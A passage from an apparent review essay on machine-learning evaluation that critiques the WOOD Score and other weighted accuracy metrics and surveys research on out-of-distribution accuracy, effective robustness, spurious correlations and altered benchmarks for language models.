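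This is evidence against the WOOD Score's central assumption, but not a direct test of it. Yauney and colleagues used the single closest match instead of an average over many, and they computed the similarities with a different model. Their sample was also small. A model that gets 95% of 250 reviews right makes only 12 or 13 mistakes in which to find a pattern. They acknowledge that they haven't disproved the general hypothesis, and that all the items may have been too similar to the training data for the differences to matter.

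The researchers found that similarity to the training data predicted accuracy when the task stayed the same and the language changed. They asked Pythia-6.9B, a model trained mostly on English, to decide whether forum posts were about bicycles or theoretical computer science. It did better on the English posts than on translations. When they asked instead whether each post had been written before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance, although the posts were just as similar to the training data. The researchers also compared several measures of similarity across a varied set of tasks and found no significant correlation between most of them, so a WOOD Score based on a different measure might give extra weight to different items.

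These experiments don't show why a model fails on an unfamiliar review. According to Premise 3, spurious biases stop helping on such items, but Mishra and colleagues did not measure whether the low-similarity reviews broke any particular pattern, such as the link between "not" and criticism. Their results would look the same if those reviews were just harder. In 2021 Mishra and Arunkumar introduced a separate score for spurious bias, which would be unnecessary if low similarity already identified the items without such bias.

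### The missing test of the incentive

Weighting SST-2's own test reviews is meant to show how well a model generalises without the need for a second dataset. The researchers had results on a second dataset, IMDb, so they could have tested the metric more directly by checking whether a model's WOOD Score on SST-2 predicted its IMDb accuracy better than its plain SST-2 accuracy did. The 2020 paper reports no such comparison.

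It also says that the weighting forces models to generalise to top a leaderboard. The arithmetic partly supports this, because a team has more to gain from improving on unfamiliar reviews under weighted accuracy than under plain accuracy. If P corrected all its mistakes on the least familiar reviews, its weighted accuracy would rise by 8 points and its plain accuracy by 5.3. Correcting all its mistakes on the most familiar reviews would add only 0.7 points to its weighted accuracy and 1.3 to its plain accuracy.

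But the experiment can't show how a team would respond to the WOOD Score, because all ten models were existing designs and nobody trained any of them to score highly. A team could follow Mishra and colleagues' recommendation to add training data that resembles the OOD items a model is likely to encounter. This may well make the model more useful, but it may also raise the score without making the model any better at handling the next unfamiliar source. And if the evaluator recalculates the similarities for each team's training data, every model will be scored with its own item weights, and the scores will no longer be comparable.

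The weights may also reflect a particular user's needs. In *A Visual Exploration of Fair Evaluation for Machine Learning*, Arunkumar, Mishra and Bryan leave the groups and weights to the user, and say that plain accuracy is appropriate for a chocolate factory where a model monitors the machines and conditions rarely change. Letting users set the weights is sensible for choosing a model, but it weakens the incentive for developers, because a leaderboard can push them in one direction only if everyone uses the same weights.

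To test the incentive, someone would have to give similar teams the same training data, rank some by plain accuracy and the others by WOOD Score, and then compare their models on reviews from a source none of the teams had seen.

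## Whether weighting by difficulty changes scores and rankings

In their 2021 follow-up, Mishra and Arunkumar trained the same ten models on SST-2 and ranked them on SST-2 and IMDb with three weighted scores. Scores fell, many models changed rank, and the researchers concluded that their metrics had corrected the overestimation of AI systems' capabilities. However, much of the fall comes from a penalty for wrong answers that would lower the scores even if every review had the same weight.

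### Three weighted scores and a penalty

The revised WOOD Score still gives more weight to reviews that are less similar to the training data, but it sorts the reviews into up to seven groups.

WSBias, short for Weighted Spurious Bias, gives less weight to reviews that simple models can classify correctly. Mishra and Arunkumar compute it in two ways. In the RoBERTa-based version, they fine-tune RoBERTa on a tenth of the test set, discard that tenth, and use the fine-tuned model to turn each remaining review into a vector. They repeatedly train two simple classifiers on random samples of these vectors and test them on the rest. A review's bias is the share of attempts in which a classifier labelled it correctly. In the four-classifier version, they train four simple classifiers on the training set and count how many label each test review correctly. Both versions need the correct labels, unlike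 the WOOD Score's similarities.

WMProb (Weighted Maximum Probability) takes its weights from the tested model's own confidence, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than an unconfident one. Suppose two classifiers each get 90% of the reviews right, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, and the weight is the confidence. A classifier that is 90% confident about everything scores 80. One that is 90% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong scores 86. This distinction makes sense for a surgical robot that can hand over to a person when its confidence is low. But a developer can raise the score by adjusting a model's confidence without changing any of its answers, so a higher WMProb doesn't necessarily mean that a model generalises better.

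All three scores use the same formula:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i k_i w_i}{\sum_i d\, w_i}, \qquad k_i = \begin{cases} d & \text{if the answer is right} \\ e & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is the review's weight, $d$ is the reward and $e$ is the penalty. With $d = 1$ and $e = 0$, the formula gives ordinary weighted accuracy. Mishra and Arunkumar also tried a "penalty only" setting with $d = 0$, but the formula then divides by zero.

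Their main results are for IMDb, with seven equal groups, a reward of 1 and a penalty of −1. The table shows the drops they report relative to accuracy. The last column shows how many of the 45 pairs of models switched order, counted from the published rankings.

| Score | Fall | Models that changed rank | Pairs that switched order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSBias, RoBERTa-based | 25–63% | 8 of 10 | 10 |
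| WSBias, four classifiers | 11–40% | 7 of 10 | 6 |
| WOOD | 15% | 9 of 10 | 8 |
| WMProb | 5–16% | 6 of 10 | 3 |

Counting changed ranks overstates how much the order changed. If the last of ten models moved to first place, all ten ranks would change, even though the other nine models stayed in the same order. Kendall's tau avoids this by subtracting the share of pairs of models that switched order from the share that didn't. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the WOOD Score it is $37/45 - 8/45$, or about 0.64.

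### How much of the fall comes from the penalty

As with the 2022 version of the WOOD Score, the penalty lowers scores without changing their order. With equal weights, it turns an accuracy of $a$ into $a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$, so 85% becomes 70%.

Applied to the IMDb accuracies that Hendrycks and colleagues published for these ten designs, the penalty alone would lower scores by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The loss would range from 7 points for RoBERTa (92.8% to 85.6%) to 26 points for the bag-of-words model (73.9% to 47.8%). As a share of each model's accuracy, it would range from 8% to 35%. Mishra and Arunkumar don't explain whether they mean percentage points or relative percentages, but for two of their metrics it makes little difference.

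The WOOD Score's fall of 15% is smaller than the average fall that the penalty alone would cause. If 15% is typical of the ten models, the extra weight on unfamiliar reviews did not lower their scores and may have raised them slightly. WMProb's falls are smaller still, so its weights must have raised the scores of at least the weaker models, which would make sense if models are right more often when they are confident. But Mishra and Arunkumar also report that every model did much worse in its most confident group, which is hard to reconcile with such a small fall.

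These estimates are rough because the accuracies come from different training runs. In Mishra and Arunkumar's runs, BERT Base had the highest accuracy on SST-2, followed by BERT Large and RoBERTa, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found the reverse order. Still, the penalty's effect can be calculated for any accuracy, and reporting scores with the same weights and $e = 0$ would have separated the penalty's effect from that of difficulty.

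With WSBias, however, the largest falls are too large for the penalty alone to explain. For a model with 75% accuracy and a fall of 63%, the penalty accounts for 25 points. It also doubles the effect of the weights, so without it the weights would have lowered the score by about 19 points if the 63% means percentage points, or about 11 if it is a share of the model's accuracy.

Mishra and Arunkumar found that WSBias lowered the scores of word-averaging models most and those of transformers least, and concluded that simple models rely too much on spurious bias. But WSBias gives extra weight to the reviews that simple classifiers get wrong. A word-averaging model is similar to a simple classifier, so it is likely to get the same reviews wrong whether or not it relies on spurious bias. For example, a simple model can easily label a review that contains "wonderful", and the connection between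 that word and praise is not spurious.

The reviews that simple classifiers get wrong will also include mislabelled ones. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measured difficulty by how much an input helps a particular kind of model to predict the label. Some of the hardest items it found in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, had wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reviews are mislabelled and all 20 land in the heaviest of seven groups, with weights from 1 to 7. A perfect classifier would have 98% accuracy, 96.5% weighted accuracy, and a score of 93% after the penalty. Of the seven points lost, two would come from the wrong labels and five from the weighting and the penalty.

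The changes in rank under WSBias also depend on how the weights are computed. RoBERTa dropped from first to fifth on IMDb under the RoBERTa-based version but only to third under the four-classifier version. One possible reason is that the RoBERTa-based version gives extra weight to reviews whose labels are hard to predict from RoBERTa's own vectors, and RoBERTa is likely to do badly on those. When Mishra and Arunkumar gave each review a weight inversely proportional to its bias, instead of dividing the reviews into groups, all ten models kept their original ranks on IMDb. As printed, this rule gives an infinite weight to a review that no classifier solved. The published tables may also contain an error, because for each version of WSBias, the rankings with grouped reviews are identical on SST-2 and IMDb although the two accuracy rankings differ.

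Mishra and Arunkumar built a tool so that users could choose the settings themselves. In an online form, they asked 32 experts in software development and testing to rate the cost and time of each task with an ordinary leaderboard and with the tool. On average, the experts estimated that the tool would reduce the effort of development and testing by 41%. Nobody measured how long the work took, and people who have just been shown a new tool may well overestimate its benefits.

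### A simple network ahead of RoBERTa

Under the WOOD Score, the convolutional network with word2vec vectors passed RoBERTa on IMDb. Mishra and Arunkumar concluded that this network generalised best of the ten models to out-of-distribution data, and that transformers fail on reviews unlike the training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite with the same designs. On IMDb, RoBERTa led by 92.8% to 81.0%. In another experiment, they trained models to rate how similar two image captions were and tested them on video captions. The correlation between the network's ratings and human ratings fell from 0.82 to 0.62, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94.

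The weights alone can't explain the contradiction. With seven equal groups and weights from 1 to 7, the average weight is 4. The worst case for RoBERTa is that all its mistakes, 7.2% of the reviews, are in the heaviest group. Its weighted accuracy would then be

$$1 - 0.072 \times \frac{7}{4} = 0.874$$

or 87.4%. If the network gets unfamiliar reviews wrong at least as often as familiar ones, as the WOOD Score assumes of models in general, its weighted accuracy can't exceed its plain accuracy of 81.0%. RoBERTa therefore wins. Mishra and Arunkumar also tried weights that rise as squares, but with weights from 1 to 49 RoBERTa would still score at least 82.4%.

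So either the network did markedly better on unfamiliar reviews than on familiar ones, which would contradict the assumption behind the metric, or the RoBERTa in this experiment was weaker than the one Hendrycks and colleagues trained. The second seems more likely, since this RoBERTa had already come third on SST-2.

The result also depends on the number of groups. The network overtook RoBERTa with six or seven equal groups, but not with two to five. With seven groups, it beat the transformers in groups 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, so its advantage wasn't confined to the least familiar reviews.

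A year later, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, accepted the finding that transformers handle OOD data best, but tested the ten designs for a different weakness by reversing some of the training labels. With 30% of the labels reversed, the transformers' average accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, while the LSTMs' fell only from 86% to 83%. The convolutional networks did worst, falling from 84% to 68%. A ranking can therefore change for good reasons when the test changes, but "robust" means something different on each test.

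### Predicting accuracy on new data

It is more useful to check whether a reweighted score predicts how a model will do on data from elsewhere. For that, the weights have to track difficulty, and similarity to the training data doesn't always track it. *Text-to-OverpassQL* (2023) tested models that translate plain-language requests into database queries for OpenStreetMap, the public map. The models did best on the requests that were least similar to any request in the training data. Similarity between the correct query and the training queries separated easy requests from hard ones much better, but an evaluator needs the correct queries to compute it.

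Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured difficulty by disagreement between models. They trained several networks on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 and averaged the probabilities that the networks gave to each class. If $p_t^j(x)$ is the average probability of class $j$ for image $x$ after round $t$ of training, the image's confusion score is

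$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j} p_t^j(x) \log p_t^j(x)$$

The score is near zero if the networks quickly settle on one class, and high if they remain divided. It requires no labels.

The researchers then sorted the ordinary test images into 40 groups by confusion score and measured a model's accuracy $A_i$ in each group. To predict its accuracy on a new set of images, they weighted each group by its share $\beta_i$ of the new set:

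$$\hat{a}_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i} \beta_i A_i$$

For example, suppose a model gets 95% of easy images and 60% of hard ones right. If 10% of the images in the ordinary test set are hard, its accuracy on that set is 91.5%. If 40% of the images in the new set are hard, its predicted accuracy on that set is 81%. The weights here are the shares of easy and hard images in the data the model will run on, whereas the WOOD Score's designer chose its weights of 1, 2 and 3.

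The method worked best on CIFAR-10.1, the set of new images that Recht and colleagues collected, and worst on CINIC-10, a collection with many wrong labels. The predictions were too low when the researchers used only the networks' uncertainty from very early in training, and too high when they used only later rounds. The fifth round gave the best predictions, but the researchers could know this only by comparing the predictions with the true accuracies.

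Şimşek and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that matters more for the 2020 argument. Their networks confidently classified planes photographed against the sea as ships, and dogs with pointed ears as cats. Because the networks agreed, these images got low confusion scores and counted as easy. The method therefore predicts the drop in accuracy caused by a larger share of confusing images, but misses the drop caused by shortcuts such as associating the sea with ships. Reweighting can improve a forecast without correcting for the spurious biases that the WOOD Score was meant to counter.

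### Weighted scores for language models

Some recent benchmarks for language models use weights too, but base them on difficulty rather than on distance from the training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*, collected 500 mathematical problems in 18 languages. Experts divided them into four equal levels, from school arithmetic to Olympiad and research problems. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are a model's accuracies on the four levels, its score is

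$$\frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 4a_3 + 8a_4}{15}$$

The top level makes up a quarter of the problems but more than half of the score. A model that solved every problem on the two lowest levels and none above them would have 50% accuracy but a score of 20%. Two of the strongest models at the time, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6 and 52.2.

A hard problem may still be familiar to a model. Many of PolyMath's top-level problems come from published competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a model may have seen them in training. Each counts eight times as much as a school problem. Wang and colleagues plotted the problems by how similar their texts were and found that the three upper levels partly overlapped. Problems with similar texts can differ greatly in difficulty, which is one reason they relied on human judgement.

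Two other benchmarks suggest how much such weights matter. In RankLLM, the difficulty-weighted ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.85 with the ranking by accuracy, so about 92% of pairs of models keep their order if there are no ties. In KGHaluBench, weighting changed mean accuracy by only 0.05 points.

Difficulty labels can also fail to match how difficult questions are for models. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) tested twelve language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and labelled each question easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three models. For the other nine, giving hard questions more weight could lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the model's accuracy at each level.

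On 148 of Pall's questions, all twelve models were right or all were wrong. Changing the weights of these questions can raise or lower everyone's score, but it can't change the order. For any two models P and Q, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect which is ahead. Let $n_P$ be the number that only P gets right, $\bar{w}_P$ their average weight, and $n_Q$ and $\bar{w}_Q$ the same for Q. If P leads by plain accuracy, Q overtakes it when

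$$\frac{\bar{w}_Q}{\bar{w}_P} > \frac{n_P}{n_Q}$$

If model P solves 30 questions that model Q misses, and Q solves 20 that P misses, Q ranks higher only if its 20 questions weigh, on average, more than one and a half times as much as P's 30. Reweighting is therefore most likely to change the ranking when two models are close in accuracy but good at different things. When one model solves nearly everything the other does and more, hardly any weights will reverse their order.

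Measures of difficulty could also help evaluate models accurately with fewer items. *ILDAE* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) analyses the difficulty of individual items in 23 datasets with this as one aim, and compares an evaluator to a teacher who can judge students quickly by choosing the right questions. This might work, since dropping Pall's 148 questions would cut the cost by more than a third and leave the ranking unchanged.

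The rule for accepting an answer can affect a ranking much more than these weights do. Pall scored the same answers once by strict text matching and once with another language model as judge. Strict matching can reject "19,000 crore" when the expected answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore". The rank correlation between the two results was −0.27, which is not significantly different from zero with twelve models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict matching but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it. If a benchmark marks correct answers as wrong because of their format, giving hard questions more weight will not fix the ranking.

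## Whether accuracy on shifted data says anything new

Testing models on new data, like reweighting a test, can leave their ranking largely unchanged. Image classifiers scored lower on ImageNetV2 but kept almost the same order. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern under many other shifts. In most of its experiments, a model's accuracy on shifted data could be predicted closely from its accuracy on the ordinary test.

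### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same dataset, varying their design, size, random seed, training time and amount of data. They tested each model on held-out items from the same source and on items from a shifted source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. The plots included over 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to the large networks of the time.

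They also stretched both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, then counts for more than a step from 60% to 61%. On these axes the points usually fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + b$$

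The table shows how well the line fitted in some of the experiments. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in (transformed) shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new pictures collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
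| CIFAR-10 | The original test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region of the world | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photos | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photos | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

A CIFAR-10 model trained for less time, or on as little as 1% of the data, stayed on the same line but at a different point. The fit in the last row is much poorer than in the others, and that row comes from one of the two real applications in the table.

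Where the linear trend between ordinary and OOD accuracy holds and slopes upwards, an OOD benchmark lowers models' scores but keeps their ranking. That would undermine premise 4, the claim about developers' incentives, because the team that leads on the ordinary test would also lead on the OOD test and could keep doing what it was doing. The OOD test would still be worth running once to find out how far accuracy falls.

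Models with similar scores can change rank even when the line fits very well. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar line to 148 models on CIFAR-10.1. Its $R^2$ was 0.996, but its predictions were off by 1.07 percentage points on average, so two models half a point apart at the top of a leaderboard could easily swap places. $R^2$ is high partly because the models in these plots range from very bad to very good.

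### Why a line might appear

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises Mania and Sra's explanation of why models' accuracies on two tests can fall along a line. This happens if any given item is about as likely to appear in one test as in the other, and if models rarely solve an item that a more accurate model gets wrong. The second condition also makes the ranking of models resistant to reweighting the items.

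Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model. Items of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and it also pushes them in a random direction. In a space with enough dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so the push does little harm to any of them. What remains is

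$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The assumption of a random direction excludes the case that the 2020 argument is about, in which a spurious bias reverses. The data then moves in a direction that some models rely on heavily, because they learned it in training. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the line can break down if the direction depends on the models under test. So their theory gives a reason to expect a line only when a shift leaves the shortcuts intact.

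### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts most of a model's OOD accuracy, a high OOD score may only mean that the model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed to measure what is left over. They fit a line to models that nobody has specially trained for robustness. Let $\beta(x)$ be the OOD accuracy that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

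$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

Two models illustrate the need for effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with the accuracy predicted from its ordinary test score. One model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the line used for the prediction halves the odds of a right answer. The first model's odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which gives a predicted accuracy of 66.7%, below its actual 75%. The second model's odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which gives a predicted accuracy of 81.8%, above its actual 76%.

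| Model | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

Model A has the lower OOD score and the higher effective robustness. Model B is still the better choice for someone who needs a model for the shifted data, because it makes slightly fewer mistakes there. But a researcher trying to make models generalise better should study how Model A was built, since the same method might improve a stronger model.

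A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to an image. The test scored each network on its worst prediction from a set of similar video frames. On one collection of videos, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. The researchers argue that a useful method has to improve both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted data.

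Few of the 204 ImageNet models tested did better on naturally shifted data than their accuracy on the standard test set predicted. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no such gain. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even there the gains were small. On four new collections of images and video frames, the leading examples among accurate models scored 1.1 to 2.1 points above the predicted accuracy, and one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below it.

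The curve also depends on how designers pick the items. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 model misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply with their accuracy, so the curve bends at ResNet-50's accuracy.

### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, seemed to be the exception. Without any training on ImageNet, it did far better on shifted versions of ImageNet than its accuracy on the original predicted. This looked like the generalisation that OOD benchmarks were supposed to encourage.

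Shi and colleagues object that ImageNet is the ordinary test only for models trained on ImageNet. To illustrate the problem with the film reviews, suppose one classifier learned from newspaper reviews and another from blogs. Each scores 90% on its own kind of review, 84% on the other kind and 80% on magazine reviews, and the line again halves the odds. With newspapers as the ordinary test, the line predicts magazine scores of 81.8% for the newspaper classifier and 72.4% for the blog classifier. Since both score 80%, the blog classifier seems to have 7.6 points of effective robustness and the newspaper classifier −1.8. With blogs as the ordinary test, the two figures are swapped. The classifiers are equally good on magazine reviews, but each looks robust when the ordinary test uses the kind of review the other was trained on.

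Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The CLIP models mostly had higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the ordinary test, and the ImageNet models had higher effective robustness when the ordinary test came from YFCC.

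Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ordinary tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on them, the prediction is

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and the three constants come from fitting many models. The line becomes a plane. In a similar comparison between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 3.91 points to 0.56, and the average error of the predictions fell from 2.22 points to 0.95.

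For CLIP, the paper reports that the gains "diminish", not that they disappear. The test images from YFCC and from LAION, another web collection, had to be labeled automatically from their captions, so one of the two baselines is noisy.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) provides evidence for the other side. Vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places in its ranking by plain OOD accuracy. The best scored 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model trained on a large dataset, and the paper infers that dataset size can't be the whole explanation. But two datasets of the same size can contain very different numbers of drawings, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP's success on drawings depended heavily on having seen other drawings in training. The two sides are partly answering different questions. CLIP's accuracy is useful to someone who needs to classify sketches,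 whatever the reason for it, but testing whether its training method produces better generalisation from the same data requires controlling for what it saw, and most of its apparent advantage may then disappear.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. One is CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10's test pictures with various kinds of damage. The fit was nearly perfect with fog, but with plain random noise $R^2$ was only 0.44. As their theory predicted, $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures.

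A more serious exception is Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in images of tissue and the shifted test uses images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The OOD test therefore adds a great deal of information here, since a hospital that chose by ordinary accuracy alone could end up with a useless model.

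A model with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. In the introductory example, the one-word classifier beat its rival by 90% to 88% on the original reviews but got only 70% on reviews from the magazine with understated critics. If the rival's accuracy stays the same both on reviews where the "not" rule works and on reviews where it fails, it will score about 91% on that magazine.

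Teney and colleagues looked for such reversals in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, using ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, but they grew, and the downward trend became clearer, when the researchers used a training method that pushes copies of a classifier to rely on different features. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the trend disappeared from the plot, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

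They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets using standard training methods. They cite earlier work on language in which copies of BERT with different random seeds had similar accuracy on MultiNLI but very different accuracy on HANS, the test designed to catch models that infer entailment from shared words. If a team picks its final model by ordinary accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, it may discard the version that generalises best.

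*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions that can produce a downward line, including wrong labels in the training data (label noise) and features irrelevant to the task (nuisance features). A network can fit a wrong label only by using something other than the real signal, and nuisance features provide many ways to do so. This may do little harm on ordinary data, but it can cause many errors when those features shift.

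Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on satellite images with a spurious link between region and label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted every noisy label, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive among models that did not fit the labels perfectly, and also when there was no noise, so the spurious link alone did not reverse it in this experiment. Most benchmarks contain far less label noise than this. More training data would not necessarily help, because it brings more wrong labels. In a simple simulation, the researchers found that larger noisy datasets raised ordinary accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy.

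### Reversals inside an average

Even when models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on a whole out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, they can do worse on some of its items. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for such items. Their method, OODSelect, picks a given number of items from an OOD test to minimize the correlation between the models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on those items. Because such a search might find a fluke, they checked the chosen items on models not used in the search.

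The largest reversal was in chest X-rays, where models had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images from a new hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Accuracy on the remaining 23% must therefore have risen steeply enough to outweigh the decline on the subset. The inverse relation appeared in about half of the OOD test data in CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not, but in only about 6% in PACS, which tests models on sketches.

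The reversals don't seem to come from general difficulty, because the correlation was near zero, not negative, on the items that models most often got wrong. But a negative correlation does not by itself identify a spurious bias. For the X-rays, the researchers could show that the subset differed from the full set in patients' sex, race and some medical conditions, though the reported differences in conditions are modest. They had no such information for the tissue images.

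One of their comparisons bears directly on the WOOD Score. They selected the OOD items farthest from the ordinary data, as measured by CLIP's vectors. On these items the correlation was often positive, sometimes more so than on random items, and selecting this way consistently missed the reversals that OODSelect found. This is evidence against premise 3, that items unlike the training data don't reward spurious biases. The comparison covers only images and one measure of distance, but the WOOD Score relies on the same idea for text.

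### Recent vision-language and language models

When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had no training on these tasks, the reversals disappeared, and accuracy on the items chosen by OODSelect had correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 with ordinary accuracy. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. A model trained on neither dataset has no ordinary test to compare with, and if the public datasets were in the models' training data, neither test is shifted.

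*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for four open vision-language models. With clear images and no misleading documents, they scored between 92.5% and 94.2%. With degraded images and documents chosen to mislead, InternVL3 scored 59.9% and LLaVA-0.5B 41.3%. Four models with nearly equal ordinary scores are too few to show whether accuracy on the two tests is linearly related, but these two models differed by almost 19 points on the harder test and by less than two on the ordinary one.

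Training against spurious correlations can also move accuracy on shifted data and accuracy on ordinary data in opposite directions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on questions in which a spurious correlation leads to the wrong answer. As the share of such questions in the training set rose, both models improved on new kinds of spurious correlation and got worse on ordinary questions. The paper suggests that the models had been using shortcuts to do well on the ordinary questions. Training on misleading cues may also have taught them to rely less on cues that are usually helpful.

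It is hard to measure a large language model's accuracy on data like its training data, because outsiders rarely know what that training data was. The GSM8k arithmetic problems are at best a rough substitute for an ordinary test, and Math-Shepherd's lead over Claude 3 Opus on them did not carry over to the newly written problems. As with CLIP, a single ordinary test is a poor baseline for models with different training data.

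### Whether a good line means a bad benchmark

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks showing the line, a linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data, don't test for spurious biases. Researchers have often taken the line as a sign that these biases do little harm in practice. The paper proves that the line disappears when a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, but most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed it. Salaudeen et al. write in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a suitable test reverses the spurious correlations or makes them much weaker.

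Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the images included a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. If a second hospital also X-rays its patients after treatment, its images will be out of distribution in respects such as equipment and population, but the shortcut will still work. Accuracy at the two hospitals may then be linearly related across models, and neither score will show which models would miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient.

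Stanford HAI reports a recommendation to favour benchmarks on which models' scores don't form a line. A line is a sensible warning sign, but its absence doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. Random noise broke the line on CIFAR-10 without reversing any link between a feature and a label, and a shift so severe that every model fails would break it too. Bowman and Dahl's objection to choosing items because models fail them could also be raised against choosing tests for the pattern of results they produce. Starting from a known change in the correlation between a feature and a label is safer. One suggestion in the audit is to look for events, such as a pandemic, that alter these correlations without anyone designing the change. For the collapsed lung, X-rays taken before treatment would be a suitable test, whether or not the models' scores on them formed a line.

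## Reworded and altered tests for language models

People outside the big AI companies rarely know what text a language model was trained on, so they can't choose test items by their distance from the training data. They can instead alter the questions in an existing benchmark and give the same model both versions. A model that has learned to solve a problem should still solve it when the wording changes. A model that has memorised the answer, or relies on a pattern in the wording, may get the altered version wrong. Because each model is compared with itself, nobody has to find one ordinary test that is fair to models with different training data.

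### Five ways to alter a question

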